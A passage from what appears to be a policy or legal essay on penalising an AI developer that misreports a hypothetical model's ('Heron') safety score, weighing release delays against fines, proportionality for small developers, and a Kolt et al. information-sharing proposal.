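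Delay targets the gain more directly, as patent law once did by taking away the claims of inventors who hid their best mode. If the $10 million gain comes from releasing Heron 20 days early, each day is worth $500,000. With *d* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.8, the regulator would need to add about 83 days of delay to cancel the expected gain. Without logs, it would need about 333 days. A day's delay costs a large company more than a small one, so the sanction adjusts to the company's size without anyone having to calculate the gain in dollars.

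A long delay would also hurt innocent customers, and one based on a false accusation could be disastrous for a small developer. The regulator should therefore limit an initial pause to the time needed to correct the report and install the protections. It should extend the pause only with proof that the company knew the report was wrong, and the company should be able to appeal the extension.

If the model is already on sale, the regulator would have to order its withdrawal or delay the company's next release. Neither would recover weights that people had already downloaded. A correction could still warn the public and a fine could still punish the company, but the regulator would have to find the higher score before release to prevent the harm.

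Under a proposal by Kolt and colleagues, only developers that contribute safety information would receive what others contribute. This reward could encourage a company to share its findings about risks, but it probably would not persuade Heron's maker to disclose a score that would delay a profitable release.
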